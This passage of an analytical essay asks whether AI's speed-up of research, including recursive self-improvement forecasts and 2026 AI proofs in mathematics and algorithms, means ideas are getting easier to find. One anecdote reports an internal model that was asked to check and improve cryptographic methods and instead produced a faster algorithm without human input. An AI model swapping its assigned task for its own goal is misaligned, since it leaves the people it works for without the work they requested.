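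The comparison with 15% is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate was probably too high, and people's work is only one of the inputs to research. Both problems make the true figure lower. But the average could hide a recent increase. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the increase would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r, falling to about 10% if r is 1.5 and rising to about 22% if r is 0.7.

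*TasteVal* allows another rough comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency with experiments had doubled for every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025, or about 16% per point. If experiments have two-thirds of the weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, that would contribute about 11% per point, and AI's other contributions, such as writing code, would have to supply the rest. The comparison assumes that companies let AI choose their experiments and that its skill on small, clearly scored tasks carries over to their largest ones. If so, AI's effect on research may already be close to the threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell whether it is above or below.

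A gain below the threshold is consistent with METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed. The threshold concerns what would happen if human labour and computing power stopped growing, but Anthropic was adding both. Such additions can accelerate progress for years before it can accelerate on its own.

### Why faster progress doesn't mean easier ideas

METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this assessment as also showing no strong diminishing returns. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself.) But progress can be steady or even accelerate while each new idea takes more work than the last. Chip density, for example, grew steadily for four decades, and the diminishing returns became visible only when Bloom and colleagues counted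 the researchers.

The same applies to AI research. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, along with research effort, so that r was 1. Efficiency then starts to rise ninefold each year, which is twice the earlier growth rate. What this says about r depends on how fast effort was growing:

| Yearly growth in research effort | r |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2 |
| 9-fold | 1 |
| 27-fold | 0.67 |

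METR's finding is consistent with all three cases. In the first, the returns to research effort have doubled. In the second, only the amount of effort has changed. In the third, returns have fallen although progress is twice as fast. These values are approximate because the method works best for steady growth.

Research effort has certainly been growing, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI announcement from July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Total effort must have grown far less, because that share started very small. To estimate r from now on, economists would need to know both how much computation the agents use and how much useful work they do. If the agents became more capable, that would count as more effort, just as hiring better researchers would.

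A more direct test would hold the agent fixed and change the starting point. Experimenters could give the same agent a budget of $1,000 to improve NanoGPT programs from several stages of the contest, without internet access. The programs should come from before agents joined the contest, because earlier agents would already have used many of the ideas that a new one could find. The agent's training data would have to end before the earliest program, since the agent might otherwise remember the later improvements. If its gains shrank from one stage to the next, ideas would be getting harder for it to find. The experimenters could then repeat the test with a stronger agent. If that agent made larger gains at every stage but they shrank just as quickly, its advantage would be a one-time improvement. Gains that shrank more slowly would be evidence of a lower β.

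## What AI results in mathematics and algorithms show

Mathematics and algorithm design are useful for comparing depletion with human limits as reasons ideas get harder to find. Newcomers have a great deal to learn, so the burden of knowledge should be heavy. Most problems need no laboratory, so slow experiments rarely explain a lack of progress. Mathematicians can also sometimes confirm depletion by proving that no better method exists.

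AI systems got better at research in mathematics and algorithms very quickly. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that AI could help an expert who was stuck, but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, AI systems were solving problems that had been open since the 1970s.

### Old problems and new searchers

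Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest network that joins them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Any algorithm that finds it has to look at every price, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. Computer scientists already had an algorithm that used random choices and whose running time grew only in that proportion. Their best algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist.

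Removing that small factor was a famous open problem for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed it in November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

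People contributed even less to the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large grids, both are sums of an enormous number of products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut for calculating it, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

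On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix grows faster than any fixed power of n. Leaving out constants, Anthropic's lower bound is n^((log n)^(1/3)), and OpenAI's is slightly weaker, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

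According to a Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), two AI companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. The timing is only weak evidence that the problem had just come within reach of any sufficiently strong searcher, because companies choose when to publish and one of them may have had its proof for weeks.

Progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, gives a clearer sign of how fast AI researchers improved, because the problem itself did not get easier. In August 2026, the website that carried the Chinese report ran a headline about Anthropic's failed attempt to prove the hypothesis. By late November, Anthropic had proved a generalised version.

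The ideas that solved these problems were still there to find, so depletion can't explain why people failed to solve them. The limits of human researchers must have caused at least part of the long delays. But those limits may have been the same in 1980 as in 2020, in which case a better searcher would bring only a one-time gain.

### What people had missed

If the burden of knowledge had held mathematicians back, one would expect AI to succeed by combining fields that few people know well. The best-documented case only partly fits this. It involves two standard problems in computer science:

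- 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps for n numbers.
- All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every pair of places on a map. The textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps for n places.

Many computer scientists assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic methods whose security relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, writing 16 million tokens (word fragments) in a single session without human input.

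The algorithm builds on earlier work that turned 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths into a problem of multiplying two long, thin matrices, or grids of numbers. Solving that problem requires only some of the entries in the product. Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm calculates all of them by repeatedly splitting the work into smaller pieces, using a formula from 1981. Claude's version skips any piece that contributes only to unwanted entries. The difficult part is showing that this saves enough work, since many wanted entries depend on the same pieces.

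All the main ideas were already in the literature. The formula was 45 years old, and during the 2010s other researchers had linked 3SUM to the matrix question to show that the matrix question was hard. The same link also turns a fast answer to the matrix question into a fast algorithm for 3SUM.

Narrow expertise is an unlikely reason for the delay. Vassilevska Williams had helped develop the theory that connects these problems, and she and Alman had both worked on the fastest known methods of matrix multiplication. They had the right general idea and had tried similar approaches with other formulas, but they hadn't found the formula that made it work. A searcher that can follow up many more possibilities with little effort has an advantage here, even if it knows no more than they did.

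On VP ≠ VNP, human researchers had gone further outside their own field than the AI systems did. Their best-known programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, used advanced algebra and geometry to compare the permanent with the determinant. Aaronson points out that neither AI proof uses it. Both begin with what he calls a highly nontrivial form of compression and end with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The compression seems to be the new part. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher quoted by 张, thinks the advance went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

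AI has also invented unfamiliar mathematical objects. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for her whole career, wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those specialists had been using (quoted by her husband in *Shtetl-Optimized*; Aaronson, 2026).

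These cases support the view that AI searches further within a field more than the view that it succeeds by connecting distant fields. If the first view is right, only some human limits would explain the delays. People have little time to pursue unpromising leads, and they may avoid constructions that look strange to them. Neither limit necessarily gets worse as knowledge accumulates.

### Proven limits and assumed ones

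Matrix multiplication is the clearest example of depletion. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers brought it to just above 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page paper that followed on 24 November, in which an OpenAI model proved that the exponent cannot go any lower.

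The exponent can fall from 3 to 2.25 at most. People had achieved about 84% of that reduction, and the AI system found the remaining 16%, so neither people nor AI systems can lower the exponent any further. Researchers can still make matrix multiplication faster in practice, because the exponent describes only how the work grows for very large matrices.

The history of the exponent also shows how hard it is to recognise depletion before someone proves a limit. Between 1990 and 2025, researchers lowered the exponent by less than 0.01, although an improvement of 0.12, more than ten times as much, remained to be found. An economist looking at those 35 years might have wrongly concluded that they had almost run out of ideas. A stall at 2.25 would look much the same unless someone proved that the exponent could go no lower.

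The other algorithms differ greatly in how much room they leave. In this table, n is the number of links for minimum spanning trees and the size of the problem for the others, and the running times leave out constants and other small factors:

| Problem | Best method before | Best method now | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.37 | n^2.25 | n^2.25 |
| Minimum spanning tree, without random choices | slightly more than n | n | n |
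| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | n |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | n² |

Solving 3SUM takes at least as long as reading the list, and finding shortest paths takes at least as long as writing down all the distances. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can come close to these minimums.

The gains on these two problems are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the work by less than 2%. Halving the work would require a list whose length is a 377-digit number. These figures also ignore the constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous. If a powerful AI system can improve a textbook algorithm by only this much after decades of human effort, one might well suspect that little remains to find.

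But the small gains are a poor measure of how much improvement is still possible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that their exponents can certainly be improved. They chose the simplest way to refute the assumptions rather than the fastest algorithm, and left out some slightly better algorithms they had generated with Claude because those were much more complicated. Their method for shortest paths also keeps only a third of one saving. They note that a fairly easy change would keep all of it, lowering the exponent from 2.9995 to about 2.998.

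The assumptions had rested partly on people's failure to disprove them. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, reproduces an unpublished text from two years earlier about why experts believed 3SUM could not be solved faster. The first reason given is that many people had tried. The writer admits that this isn't mathematical evidence, and the only other support is the writer's own opinion.

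Later in October, AI overturned another supposed limit, the exponential-time hypothesis. This hypothesis, from 1999, was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a long list of simple logical conditions, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, and Anthropic followed with its own paper. The new algorithm also refuted a closely related hypothesis, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed among those that their method did not affect. They had suggested that refuting it might need other techniques.

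Experts made the opposite mistake about matrix multiplication. They had long conjectured an exponent of about 2, so they expected more room for improvement than there was. People evidently both overestimate and underestimate how many ideas remain, even when they can state the question exactly. Estimates of how much improvement is left in AI algorithms deserve at least as much caution, because nobody has proved a useful limit on how far these algorithms can improve.

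### The search for record curves

A contest over elliptic curves shows what happens when AI greatly speeds up a search but doesn't find a new method. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Some have infinitely many solutions in which x and y are fractions. The curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all the others. Most curves have a rank of 0 or 1, and higher ranks quickly become very rare.

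Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the race to find elliptic curves of higher rank. The mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Two Anthropic employees then used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273* dates the first to 20 August 2026, and *curve #302* dates the second to three days later. Elkies, Klagsbrun and the amateur mathematician Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32 by 17 October, when theHigherGeometer (2026) posted its equation online. That was still the record a month later.

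All these curves came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a particular kind of geometric surface. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10 billion billion curves. They have found thousands of rank at least 30 or 31, but only three of rank at least 32. If curves of rank 33 are rarer by a similar factor, finding one with the same technique might take a search hundreds or thousands of times as large.

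This closely resembles Kortum's model of random draws. AI has made each draw much easier, but the next record still takes far more draws. Li has slightly enlarged the pool by finding several other surfaces that yield curves of high rank, but none has yet produced a curve of rank 33.

However, the ideas may not have run out, because nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, a mathematician who helped find one of the three record curves, told Quanta Magazine that settling the question would probably take a new idea. His collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that someone had a secret method for reaching any rank. The records didn't come, and he sees no hint that any person or AI system has such a method. As with agents that stall on optimisation problems, the current technique may be nearly exhausted while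 better ones remain undiscovered.

### Successes, failures and the backlog

Research productivity is hard to estimate from these results because companies announce successes and rarely count failures. The session that produced the 3SUM algorithm used 16 million tokens. If one such session in a thousand leads to a major result, each major result takes 16 billion tokens on average. Companies also choose which problems to attempt and may quickly drop those where they make little progress.

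A few failures are public, including the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that they could not extend their improvement to the versions of 3SUM that ask for four or more numbers, or find a faster way to decide whether any three of n points lie on a straight line. The P versus NP question, whose algebraic counterpart is VP versus VNP, also remains open.

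Companies can also miss their AI's successes. The proof that matrix multiplication has an exponent of 9/4 relies on a new result about how large a circuit must be to decide whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this result solved another old problem, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. How much mathematics people can read and understand may now limit what they gain from AI proofs, even when it no longer limits what AI can prove.

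Even a complete count of successes and failures could mislead, because mathematics had a large backlog of unsolved problems. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 problems a year and solve 90 of them. After 50 years, 500 remain open. They then start using an AI system that can solve 80% of the problems people can't. In its first year, it solves 408 problems, including eight of the ten that people left unsolved that year. After that, it solves only eight a year. The total number of problems solved rises from 90 a year to 498, then falls to 98.

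The lasting increase in research productivity is about 9%. The rest of the apparent increase in the first year, which is more than fivefold, is a one-time gain. OpenAI's release of October 2026 may have been partly a burst of this kind. Aaronson reports that it contained 372 results, all published on the same day. The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture was dated almost two weeks earlier, so the timing of the burst partly reflects when OpenAI chose to publish.

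The backlog may not run out quickly. A stronger model can solve some of the problems its predecessor left, and the important results that followed in late October and November suggest that this was happening. New results also raise new questions. After the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis, for instance, researchers have to find the true exponents for dozens of related problems. The example above assumes that the number of worthwhile problems posed each year stays the same, which may be wrong if AI can also pose good problems.

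Researchers could find out how much of the burst came from the backlog by giving the same AI system problems that mathematicians first posed in 1980, 2000 and 2026. They would choose the problems without considering how likely the system seemed to solve them, and record every attempt and the computation it used. If the system solved many old problems but few new ones of similar importance, the present pace would be unlikely to last. Repeating the test with later models would show whether each further group of problems took more computation to solve.

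### From proofs to AI research

AI research probably has a backlog too, since agents have already found useful changes to training programs that experts had not tried. Even a one-time gain could matter a lot there, because it might help produce the next generation of agents.

The speed of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to the speed of AI research. A proof checker can reject thousands of failed formal proofs without anyone building or training anything. There is usually no proof that a new method for training AI works, so researchers have to test it with experiments, which require computation.

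Proofs also settle a question for good, whereas experiments often give noisy results. Some parts of AI research are closer to mathematics, such as making a calculation faster without changing its result, and a few of these have firm limits too. Even a more intelligent researcher can't remove steps from an algorithm that already uses the fewest possible, although a different kind of model might not need the calculation.
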